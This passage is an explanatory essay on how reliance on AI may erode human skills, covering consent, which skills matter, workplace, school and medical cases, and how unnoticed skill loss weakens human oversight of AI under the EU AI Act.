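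Reliance on AI could also change what people care about. Margondai and colleagues predict a final stage that they call *preference inversion*, in which people stop experiencing their dependence on AI as a weakness and come to prefer it. They have not tested this prediction. Some programmers refused to join METR's second trial because they would have had to work without AI, but they may have preferred working with it only because it was useful.

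Skill loss can also alter a person's judgement of it in a simpler way. If Kruger and Dunning are right that people need skill to recognise good work, a translator who has lost some of her skill at writing good sentences may also be unable to notice what is missing from the assistant's. Suppose a test shows that she has lost 15 points, more than the 10 she said she would accept, but she no longer minds. She may have learned that the skill mattered less than she had thought, or she may have lost the ability to see why it mattered, and she can't tell which from the fact that she is content.

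Surveys showing that users are satisfied would not settle the question either. Jacobs observes that if no vampires regretted becoming vampires, this would be less reassuring than it sounds, since vampires judge their lives by vampire values. Similarly, being happy with their dependence on AI does not show that people would have agreed to it beforehand.

Defenders of ordinary consent can reply that people make transformative choices all the time and nobody calls those choices invalid. Ezra's consent to sex was valid although he did not know what it was like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar replies to Paul, including the view that a patient can validly consent to an experience she cannot imagine if she knows this and still wants to go ahead. These replies are convincing about whether consent gives permission, but they do not explain how a person can tell whether the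 choice suits her, which is the difficulty Paul raises.

Jacobs describes a transformative choice as a leap of faith, in which a person commits herself to discovering what the experience is like and who she will become. This description fits new parents, who soon find out that their lives have changed. But someone whose skill fades unnoticed becomes a different kind of professional without realizing it, so she can't decide whether she likes the change.

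### Selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that adults should be free to run their own lives, even badly, as long as they do not harm others. He made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, because we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and this choice would leave him with none. His argument applies even to someone who is well informed, sensible and under no pressure, and who would be content as a slave.

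The American philosopher Joel Feinberg found this hard to reconcile with the idea that people are sovereign over their own lives. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he held that the state may protect people from themselves only when their conduct is substantially non-voluntary. On this view, people may choose to become slaves if the choice is fully voluntary. But the state could still refuse to enforce slavery contracts, because it can't reliably tell which are voluntary, and a mistake would be irreversible.

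In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, Green (2025) imagines people who depend on AI for everything except having wants. Green calls them effectively enslaved and denies that they chose this future voluntarily in the sense that informed consent requires. Green argues that if we see people selling themselves into slavery, perhaps without realising it, we owe it to them to stop them.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) reaches a similar conclusion even about an AI that is far more capable than people and acts entirely in their interests. Krook compares life under such a system to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them well. People would keep handing over decisions because their own would turn out worse, and would lose the ability to decide for themselves. Krook argues that nothing could compensate for this loss, however content people were,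 and notes that American slaveholders also defended slavery by claiming that the people they enslaved were happy.

The comparison to slavery doesn't fit the loss of a single skill well. A translator who can no longer translate unaided can still cancel her subscription, take a course or change careers. The company may be able to charge her more because she depends on it, but it has no right to command her. Mill accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to limit their freedom in particular ways. Most people can't grow their own food or repair their own cars, but that doesn't make them slaves to farmers or mechanics.

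Losing skills to AI is more like selling oneself into slavery if people lose the ability to weigh up options and act on their conclusions. Someone who lets AI choose her job, her friends and her opinions may eventually lack the judgement to decide whether to continue. Her earlier choices would then have undermined her later ones, which is what Mill objected to in voluntary slavery.

There is little evidence that AI use leaves people unable to decide to stop using it, and none of the studies described so far found this. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, but the scores were self-assessed. The review by Cash and colleagues suggests that basic mental abilities may resist erosion better than particular skills.

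Feinberg's argument applies more directly to an unnoticed loss, because it doesn't require the loss to be total. If the translator doesn't know that she is losing her skill, her continued use may not be fully voluntary, and other people have a reason to step in. That does not yet justify stopping her, as Green proposes. Mill considered a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger. A passer-by may seize him if he is certain to fall and there is no time to warn him, but if there is only a risk, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. A skill takes months or years to fade, so there is time to warn the translator.

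## Which skills may be given up, and who decides when the user does not choose the tool?

A warning helps the translator only if her skill is worth keeping and she is free to act on it. People have let tools replace many skills and seldom want those skills back. The translator can cancel her subscription, but an employee whose company requires AI, a pupil whose school supplies it, or a patient whose doctor relies on it has much less say in whether it is used.

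### Skills that people do not miss

The economist Autor (2024) lists shoeing horses, typesetting, fur-trapping and checking spelling among the skills that once earned good money and are now obsolete or automated. Many of today's best-paid jobs, such as oncologist and software engineer, did not exist until an innovation created a need for them.

People worried about losing skills to new tools long before computers. *The Age of De-Skilling* (Appiah, 2025) retells Plato's myth of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make people forgetful. Appiah thinks the king was partly right, because bards no longer had to memorize epics. But writing also made law, reliable history and science possible. Similarly, Ford Model T owners had to set the ignition by ear, which few drivers today would want to do.

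These examples show that losing a skill can be worthwhile, but they are not a fair sample, because the losses that turned out well are the easiest to remember. In many of them, people also stopped needing the skill to use the tool. Drivers can rely on a modern engine without understanding it, but an AI translation may still need a translator who can spot its mistakes.

### Is a reliable tool part of the user's ability?

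Some philosophers might deny that the radiologist in the opening example has lost anything. Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), argue that when something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if the brain did it, that thing is part of the person's thinking. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook. They would treat a calculator that someone always carries in a similar way. On this view, the radiologist's ability is the 90 scans out of 100 that she gets right with the system. Her score of 72 without it is no better a measure of her ability than a test without the notebook would be of Otto's memory.

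Otto relies on his notebook constantly, can consult it easily and automatically accepts what it says. He also endorsed the entries when he wrote them, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this past endorsement is essential. An AI system meets these conditions less well. The radiologist has never endorsed its reading of a new scan, and if she accepts every reading automatically, she will accept the wrong ones too. If she checks each reading, the system is more like a colleague than a part of her mind, and checking requires the skill she is losing.

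Losing a tool can be serious even when the tool counts as part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers say that removing such a tool lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as wrong as interfering with the person. If they are right, people have a strong reason to care who can switch the tool off or raise its price.

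*AI as Part of Self* (2026) also treats AI as a possible extension of the mind and argues that the danger lies more in "unstructured delegation" than in deskilling itself. It warns that AI could take over evaluating and deciding what ought to be done, while people get no new role that keeps their judgement in use.

### Core human capacities

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, accepts that people can lose some skills harmlessly, such as hunting, basket-weaving and coding, but argues that losing the core human capacities is always bad. These are the capacities to know and reason, to form moral and caring relationships, to create, and to persist with something difficult. Ferdman's reason is that using them well is part of what makes a life go well. Someone who reaches the summit of Everest by helicopter, for example, misses most of what makes climbing it an achievement.

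Ferdman does not blame individuals for the loss, because people develop their capacities in response to what their surroundings invite them to do. A library invites people to read, and an always-available AI assistant invites them to let it plan their day. One scheduling app prompts its user to choose priorities, fits the tasks into a calendar and signals when to take a break. Someone who relies on such tools for everything follows plans instead of making them. Ferdman thinks only "virtuous superheroes" would resist that invitation all day, so society has a duty to provide surroundings that encourage people to use their capacities.

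The argument also casts doubt on consent. According to Ferdman, people learn to value a skill while becoming good at it, usually with a mentor's help. Someone who never develops the skill very far may see no reason to object to losing it.

Ferdman's distinction is difficult to apply because people exercise their capacities through particular skills. Letting a machine do the washing is harmless, and letting an app choose the route may be too, but Ferdman warns that automating many such activities at once could leave people with too little practice. It is unclear when that happens. The argument also depends on a disputed view of the good life. Someone who thinks a good life is simply a happy one may see nothing wrong with contentedly following an app's plans.

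In 2015, the philosopher Shannon Vallor made a related argument about moral skill, adapting the sociological debate about deskilled jobs. People need practice to become good at moral judgement, and technology can take that practice away. A soldier whose weapon selects its own targets gets less practice at deciding when to hold fire. Vallor thought that technology could also improve moral skills, but that market and cultural forces were not encouraging this. A review of Vallor's later book, *Technology and the Virtues*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* argues in reply that tools have always shaped human virtues. Courage means something different to a person who steers a canoe by the stars than to an airline passenger. That is a good reason not to treat every change in moral skill as a loss, but it does not show that people would keep their judgement if they stopped using it.

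A 2026 conference abstract, *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, bases its criteria on autonomy, which people with different ideas of the good life can all value. It would protect the abilities people need to make informed decisions about their lives and to govern themselves democratically, as well as abilities that AI cannot simulate, among which it counts moral thinking. It accepts pocket calculators and robot vacuum cleaners but objects to asking a language model whom to date or having one write a person's first academic essay.

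The criterion about simulation is the weakest of these. People disagree about what AI can simulate, and the answer may change with the next model, but making one's own moral decisions is important either way. The abstract also supports its position by appealing to an electromagnetic pulse, which could disable electronic equipment over a wide area. This argument may justify preserving too many skills, because after such a disaster people would need to know how to grow food and set bones at least as urgently as how to run a democracy.

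### Could basic mental abilities survive?

Cash and colleagues argue that skills may fade while the basic abilities beneath them, which are hard to improve by training, stay much the same. When training does help, people seem to use their existing mental resources more efficiently rather than gain more. If disuse also has little effect on these abilities, people who hand a task to AI would lose the skill for it but could still relearn it.

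This does not necessarily follow, because an ability could be hard to raise above its usual level and still decline through neglect. Because schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly, Cash and colleagues leave open whether years of offloading to AI, or offloading in early childhood, could also affect those abilities.

Even if people's basic abilities are resilient, some of the capacities on Ferdman's list could still decline. Good reasoning draws on memory and attention, but it also takes practice. Ferdman treats the core capacities as skills that people acquire slowly, through experience and mistakes. Someone's judgement could therefore get worse while their working memory stayed the same.

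### Testing the criteria on five skills

| Skill | A core capacity for Ferdman? | Protected by the fundamental skills approach? | Could others be harmed if nobody at hand had it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | No | Not calculation, but perhaps rough estimation | Rarely |
| Route-finding | No | No | Sometimes, as at sea |
| Debugging | No | No | Yes |
| Medical diagnosis | Not as a specialised skill | No | Yes |
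| Moral judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ferdman mentions navigation and coding as specialised skills, and the conference abstract mentions calculators. The other answers come from applying the sources' criteria to cases the sources do not discuss.

Mental arithmetic combines calculating with judging whether an answer is plausible. Losing some skill at calculating may do little harm. According to Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes*, research has generally found that pupils with sustained access to calculators tried a wider range of approaches to problems. But a voter who reads that a scheme will cost £1 billion in a country of 50 million people should still be able to tell that this is about £20 each, not £200. The students who trusted a faulty calculator show that having a calculator does not guarantee this ability.

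Most people can probably give up route-finding as long as somebody keeps the skill. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching basic navigation by the stars because it feared that an enemy could jam GPS. Appiah points out that most sailors will never need it, but a few who are good at it may be enough for a fleet.

Both sets of criteria mostly concern what a skill does for the person who has it, or for that person's role as a citizen. This leaves a gap for skills such as debugging and diagnosis, whose loss can harm other people. A doctor who can no longer read a scan unaided may still lead a full and independent life, but a patient suffers if she misses a diagnosis. So it also matters who would be harmed if the tool failed and nobody nearby could do the work. By this standard, a hobbyist may let AI find every fault in a computer game, but at least some of the engineers responsible for a hospital's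 software must still be able to find faults themselves.

Moral judgement passes every test, though this does not rule out all help from AI. *AI as IA* (2025) considers Theodore, who lets an AI adviser do his ethical reasoning for him. A defender of the extended mind could say that Theodore is still doing the reasoning, because the adviser has become part of him. *AI as IA* suggests that it is better to distinguish between uses, since some replace ethical reasoning but many need not. For example, a device could warn its user when they are in a physical state in which people tend to act badly, or track progress towards a charitable goal, and leave the decision to the user.

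### An employee who has to use AI

Suppose a company requires a programmer to use an AI agent for all her work. She may have agreed to the policy, but informed consent requires her to be largely free of other people's control, and she could lose her job if she refused. In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) use *forced over-reliance* for cases in which people have to depend on a system to avoid exclusion. The programmer needs a different remedy from people who rely on AI because they trust it too much, since telling her about the risk does not give her a way to avoid it.

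Wages are supposed to compensate employees for unwelcome orders, but a fading skill is hard to price. The programmer's salary pays for this year's work, while the loss may reduce what she can earn elsewhere for years, and neither she nor her employer knows how large the loss will be. Losing the skill could also weaken her position in her present job. Newport, in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, draws on Braverman to warn that employees become easier to control as they hand more skilled work to machines. The extended-mind view leads to a similar worry, because if the agent is part of the programmer's ability, her employer controls that part and keeps it when she leaves.

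A worker has little chance of changing her employer's AI policy by herself, and if she works unaided to stay in practice, she may look slow beside her colleagues. A union could bargain for paid time without AI or for a right to refuse it. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios bars companies from requiring writers to use AI. But a collective agreement can bind members who did not consent to it. Members close to retirement could vote for higher pay over protected practice time, which the youngest members need most.

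The law on noise at work offers another model, because hearing can also fade too slowly for people to notice. American employers must offer yearly hearing tests to workers exposed to an average of at least 85 decibels over an eight-hour shift, even if the workers agreed to the noise. Unlike damaged hearing, a lost skill can often be regained, so the case for a similar legal duty is strongest in jobs where someone may need the skill before there is time to relearn it.

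### A pupil whose school supplies it

A pupil who starts using her school's AI writing tool at age 11 cannot give meaningful consent. She has to go to school, and she is too young to judge what writing will be worth to her.

Her parents can decide for her, as they do about medical treatment, but good marks may mislead them too. *AI self-replacement* (Sadki, 2026) reports a talk by Stephan Vincent-Lancrin, lead editor of an OECD report on digital education. He criticised the assumption that pupils who perform better must have the knowledge and skills, and described a study in which students who used ChatGPT for homework gained nothing on a later test.

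There are also limits to what parents may agree to for their children. Feinberg argued that children have a *right to an open future*, which means that adults must keep important options available until the child is old enough to choose between them. The fundamental skills approach appeals to this right. Unlike an adult who stops writing, a child who never learns to write has no experience of the skill and loses the chance to decide whether to keep it.

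Schools do not usually need consent for what they teach, and a 12-year-old cannot refuse to learn algebra. A better test is whether the school could justify its choice of AI tool to the pupil once she has grown up. It could probably defend a tutor that gave her hints, but it would have trouble defending a tool that wrote all her essays, even if her parents had signed a consent form.

School policy is therefore a better safeguard than a permission slip, if it covers what the school teaches and examines as well as which tools it buys. Vincent-Lancrin reported that close to 80% of high school and vocational students in several countries use generative AI, so a school that removed AI from its classrooms but kept grading the same homework would not change much.

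### A patient whose doctor has lost skill

Suppose a patient books a colonoscopy with a doctor whose unaided detection rate has fallen. The patient bears the risk from that decline. She chooses freely to have the procedure, but nobody asks her about the decline. The doctor probably couldn't tell her about it, since detecting it in the doctor's own records might take about eleven years.

The patient may reasonably care only about how well the doctor and the AI system work together. Appiah argues that patients gain even if doctors become slightly less skilled, citing pooled data from 24,000 patients in which AI raised detection by roughly a fifth. Whether he is right depends on how much skill doctors lose. Suppose AI raises any doctor's detection rate by a fifth. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28.4% of patients unaided would find them in about 34% with AI. But if her unaided rate fell to 22.4%,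 as happened in Poland, she would find them in only about 27% with AI, less than she used to find alone. Patients still benefit as long as her unaided rate stays above 23.7%. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether doctors lose that much skill, so Appiah may well be right about most clinics, but the average gain from using AI does not prove it.

The doctor can't disclose a loss she doesn't know about, so her patients can't consent to it, and professional standards have to protect them instead. Patients already depend on such standards. Few ask to see a surgeon's examination results, because they trust licensing bodies and hospitals to keep out anyone who can't do the job. A standard for doctors who use AI should depend on whether the work can wait while a broken system is repaired. A clinic can postpone routine screening, so its patients mainly need doctors who perform well with AI.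 But a doctor treating someone who is bleeding internally needs to be competent without it.

Having doctors examine some patients without AI to maintain their skills raises a further problem of consent. If AI would have raised detection from 28% to 34%, a doctor will miss adenomas that she could have found with it in about six of every 100 patients she examines this way. Those patients take a risk for the benefit of later ones, so she ought to ask for their consent first.

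### When a whole profession loses the skill

Even when people choose freely and understand the risks, they can collectively lose a skill that they all want someone to keep. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, and 50 who could work without AI would be enough to cope with an outage and train others. Staying in practice costs a member £2,000 a year, so keeping 50 in practice would cost £100,000. The profession should keep them, because they are worth £1 million a year to it, or £1,000 to each member. But a member who stays in practice pays £2,000 and gets back at most £1,000, so it makes sense for each of them to stop, and if they all do, the profession loses the skill. The members could solve the problem by contributing £100 each a year to pay 50 colleagues to keep it.

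Members may not realise that they need to, because each can assume that someone else still has the skill. Šucha (2026), in *Preserving Human Agency in the Age of AI*, asks which human capabilities people are silently losing and whether anyone is measuring the loss. Members are also likely to lose the same skill. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that people may always delegate one kind of task first, because automating it frees the most attention. The paper identifies no sure way to prevent this, since automating that task first is often justified.

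Shared tools make skill loss more dangerous. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* warns that AI could create single points of failure in health systems. If ten hospitals depend on the same system, all ten may lose it at once, and none will have spare staff to lend to the others.

Appiah's suggestion that a reserve skill need only exist somewhere works if the people who have it can help in time. A botanist can identify a tree from a photograph next week, but a specialist in another city can't take over a colonoscopy halfway through. The reserve also has to include people who can teach. *AI as Teammate* describes skill decay as the easiest kind of deskilling to reverse, at least in principle, because people can go back to practising. That is much harder if everyone who could correct their mistakes has retired.

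Somebody also has to decide how large the reserve should be. The Naval Academy could decide by itself to teach celestial navigation again, but a profession whose members work independently needs a licensing body, an employer or the state to act for all of them. Future patients and trainees may have the most to lose, but they have no say in the decision.

A reserve of experts cannot make up for the loss of moral and political judgement among everyone else. Appiah uses the term *constitutive* deskilling for the loss of capacities such as judgement, imagination and empathy, which people need every day and not just in emergencies. A few sailors can navigate for a whole fleet, but if only 50 people in a country could still weigh up a political argument, everyone else would have to rely on their conclusions, and an election would show little more than whom voters trusted.

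## What does unnoticed skill loss do to human oversight of AI?

Many organisations let an AI system do a task on condition that a person checks the result and can overrule it, an arrangement called *human oversight*. It works only if the overseer can spot the system's mistakes, which often requires the same skill as doing the task the system has taken over.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

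*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed on to step in when something went wrong. Designers who thought people were unreliable automated everything they could and left operators with the tasks they did not know how to automate. Operators therefore had to handle the hardest cases without the practice that easier ones would have given them.

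One of the paper's examples is moving a plant's output to a new level. An experienced operator does this smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching a computer do it may have become inexperienced again. When she takes over, she may be unable to tell whether the output is swinging because the plant is faulty or because she misjudged her last action. If she doesn't know she is out of practice, she will probably blame the plant. She also tends to take over when something has already gone wrong, when she needs more skill than usual.

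Knowledge of how a plant behaves fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants ran well only because the people monitoring them had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) similarly argues that today's productivity gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed, while firms are hiring fewer of the juniors who would have succeeded them.

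Monitoring a machine is also difficult because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the problems described in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* remained. It relied on published or reported cases, so it could not establish how common these ironies are.

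### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can make an overseer miss a mistake that she has the skill to catch. Unlike skill loss, it should end when the machine is switched off. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes *overreliance*, accepting wrong output or delegating unwisely in a particular case, from *overdependence*, a lasting pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgement. Either can occur without the other, and both can lead to deskilling.

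In an experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how far wrong advice can mislead experts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each scan, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

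| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were less than three percentage points more accurate than the least experienced when the AI's advice was right, but almost 26 points more accurate when it was wrong. A hospital whose AI is nearly always right would therefore learn little from its everyday results about which radiologists could catch a mistake.

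These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice, so we can't tell from them how many of the 12 scans the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. The simulated system was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, and people might respond differently to a tool that rarely makes mistakes.

A more recent experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

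Without the AI, the inexperienced readers had been as good as the experts at dismissing these harmless features, but many then gave up a correct judgement because the AI disagreed. If this holds more widely, overseers need more than unaided skill, perhaps the confidence to trust their own reading over the AI's. But 30 readings per group is very few, and these results concern false alarms, not aneurysms the AI missed.

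Researchers can easily mistake a lack of skill for automation bias if they don't also have doctors read the same scans without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That count would include trainees who never knew the right answer as well as those who knew it and abandoned it.

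Automation bias and skill loss need different remedies. An overseer with automation bias may need a different display or more time to form her own view, while one who has lost the skill needs practice. Warnings may not help with either problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

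A team can defer too much to AI and lose its own skills at the same time. In the radiation oncology study by Ehsan and colleagues, some clinicians began deferring to the AI's treatment plans even when their experience suggested otherwise, while others felt their own planning skills were fading. The two problems could reinforce each other, because someone who can no longer make a good plan has less reason to doubt the AI's.

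### A safety estimate that nobody updates

Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 5% of cases. When an organisation introduces it, a test shows that human reviewers catch 70% of those mistakes. The other 30% get through, so the error rate after review is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. Some years later, the reviewers have lost skill and catch only 40%, so the error rate after review rises to 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. With 10,000 cases a year, 300 mistakes get through annually instead of 150.

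An organisation that knew about the decline could respond, for example by adding a second reviewer. If she also caught 40% of the mistakes that reached her, the error rate would fall to 1.8%. An organisation that still believes the old figure has no reason to hire her, and it may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Suppose it accepts an error rate of up to 2% and is considering using the system for harder cases, in which the AI errs 6% of the time. It expects an error rate of 1.8% after review and approves the plan, but the actual rate is 3.6%.

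A better AI system makes fewer mistakes, but it does not correct an organisation's estimate of the share its reviewers miss. If the organisation assumes they miss 30% when they really miss 60%, twice as many mistakes will get through as it expects, however good the system is.

The estimate is even further off if the organisation relies on its reviewers to find out how often the AI is wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of the 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases will report 350. The organisation divides 350 by 0.70 and correctly gets 500. Once the reviewers catch only 40%, they report 200, and dividing by 0.70 gives 286. The AI's error rate seems to have fallen from 5% to 2.9%, and the organisation thinks that about 86 mistakes got past review, when 300 did. It mistakes its reviewers' loss of skill for an improvement in the AI, and might even cut back on reviewing as a result.

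These figures are invented, but *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts a similar pattern. Staff keep doing superficial checks while losing the expertise for substantive ones, and the organisation stays confident until a crisis. For example, a reviewer might still confirm that every field in a treatment plan is complete but be unable to tell that the dose is wrong. Ehsan and colleagues call the early stage in their hospital system, when the AI's benefits made up for any loss, "asymptomatic". Even so, one staff member warned that if the AI were out of action for a week, the department would be in trouble before people remembered how to work without it.

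When an overseer and an AI get good results together, those results can hide the overseer's loss of skill both from her and from the managers who decide how much to trust the system. If she notices her decline but doesn't report it, the managers will overestimate her skill just as much as if she hadn't noticed.

### AI that is usually right

How closely people check an AI system depends partly on how often it errs. In Tuck School of Business' *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a podcast, the business professors Alva Taylor and Rob Shumsky explain a model of this that they built with their colleague James Siderius. In the model, a worker receives output from an AI and decides whether to check it or pass it on. It assumes that:

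- passing the output on is easier than checking it
- the worker may earn a bonus for good work but does not bear the full cost of mistakes
- people who stop paying attention gradually lose expertise, and do so faster on complex tasks.

Taylor and Shumsky find that problems arise when the AI is generally reliable but sometimes wrong. Workers then tend to pass its output on, and gradually lose the skill they would need to catch its mistakes. If the AI is predictably bad, they know to check it, and if it is perfect, they can stop checking and still get good results.

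A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Suppose checking one item takes effort that a worker values at £2 and always reveals a mistake if there is one. A mistake that gets through costs her £20 of her bonus and the company £100. Checking is worthwhile for her only if the AI errs in more than 10% of cases, since 10% of £20 is £2. For the company, a check is worth more than £2 if the AI errs in more than 2% of cases. If the error rate is between 2% and 10%, the company wants her to check, but she would rather not.

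The company could make her check by raising what she stands to lose. That sum would have to be £40 at an error rate of 5% and £80 at 2.5%, so better AI makes it more expensive to keep her attentive. This helps explain why, in the model, improving the AI can reduce a company's profits in this middle range.

Skill loss makes the problem worse. If the worker realises that she now finds only 40% of the AI's mistakes when she checks, each check saves her less of her bonus on average, and she has a reason to check only if the AI errs in more than 25% of cases. A worker who has not noticed the loss would go on checking but would miss most of the mistakes.

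In the full model, organisations with highly complex work tend to end up with either mostly non-experts who rely on AI or skilled experts who stay fully engaged. Making it easier to relearn a skill can backfire, because people become less vigilant when they think they can catch up later.

The model is consistent with people losing their skills even if the AI is perfect, since they would have even less reason to practise. The loss would not harm the output as long as the AI kept working. The accountants' software was almost never wrong, and the damage came when their firm replaced it. The model is therefore a better guide to mistakes that an overseer misses than to what happens when the tool is gone.

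It also depends on people being unable to predict where the AI will fail, since otherwise they could check only the risky cases. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI performance as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks and failing at simpler ones. Systems have improved quickly since then, but Taylor expects the problem to persist because people give better AI harder work. This is plausible for a profession as a whole, though some individual tasks may well become safe enough to leave unchecked.

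Another limit of the model is that its workers neglect checking because it isn't worth the effort to them. A conscientious overseer may check every case and still miss mistakes because she has lost skill without knowing it. A larger bonus could make her look harder, but she would still lack the skill.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed this duty. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the EU's existing product laws, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A separate duty on AI literacy also covers other AI systems.

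| Provision | Who has the duty? | What must they do? | Must anyone test overseers' unaided skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Providers, which develop high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use | No |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers, which use high-risk systems in their work | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Not expressly |
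| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems in general | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | No |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, but the article does not mention that they might lose skill. Its requirements concern the system's design, so a provider could supply a clear display and a stop button even if the overseer has lost the skill to judge when to stop the system.

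The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 and several other duties for certain products if other EU law protects people at least as well. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the affected articles, which do not include Article 26.

Article 26(2) comes closest to requiring a test. *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, from Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the wording, which requires "necessary competence" but doesn't define it. One could reasonably argue that an overseer whose job is to catch misread scans must be able to read a scan herself. But the paragraph sets no test and no date for checking again, and the next one leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital might therefore rely on a qualification that a radiologist earned twenty years ago. American flying rules are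 stricter, because pilots may fly on instruments only if they have practised recently.

Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. The logs might show that an overseer has begun to overrule the system less often, but that could mean either that the system has improved or that the overseer has got worse. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months is unlikely to notice a decline that takes years.

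Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed this on the grounds that strict duties did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. Organisations now only have to take measures to support literacy. In practice, they have to document training but not certify any individual's competence, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

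Even the old version would not have protected the skills that overseers need, because knowing about AI is different from knowing the work. A loan officer can learn how language models make mistakes and still be unable to spot a bad loan. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* warns that workers may become more confident in using AI while they lose the knowledge they need to recognise its failures. A course in AI literacy could add to that confidence.

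None of the three provisions expressly requires anyone to test what overseers can do without the system. A regulator could still interpret "necessary competence" as requiring such tests, and rules for a particular profession could also require them.

### Can people oversee work they could not do?

Overseers may not need the skills that AI takes over. Film critics judge camera work without operating a camera, and wine critics rate wines they could not make. The working paper *Can You Judge without Doing?* uses these examples to ask when a judge needs experience doing the work. Its answer depends on whether quality is evident in the finished product and whether a judge can learn what to look for without producing anything. It predicts that people will lose the ability to evaluate some kinds of work but not others.

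A careful reader can judge most of a business letter's quality from the text alone. That may not be enough for a market research report, because its value also depends on whether the analyst looked for evidence against the conclusion. Someone who has never done such research may not think to ask whether the analyst did.

In medical imaging, the effect of skill loss on oversight depends on the type of mistake the AI makes. If it marks a harmless shadow, the radiologist has to judge only that shadow. But to catch a tumour the AI missed, she has to search the whole scan, which is the task the system was supposed to do for her. A radiologist who has lost the skill of searching may therefore still be good at rejecting false alarms but fail to find what the AI missed.

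Another reply is that AI can check AI. In the example with a 5% error rate, suppose an automatic checker catches 80% of the mistakes, which lowers the error rate to 1%. If the weakened reviewers catch 40% of the remaining mistakes, the final error rate is 0.6%, compared with 1.5% when the reviewers were at their best and had no checker. AI could therefore more than make up for the skill they have lost. But a checker with the same blind spots as the first system might catch only 20% of its mistakes, and the final error rate would then be 2.4%.

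How well an AI can check another AI's work depends on what it can verify. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that a language model asked to assess an answer often judges it by how correct it looks. Newer systems can collect evidence and run checks, such as running a program to test it. A failed test is informative even to people who couldn't have written the code.

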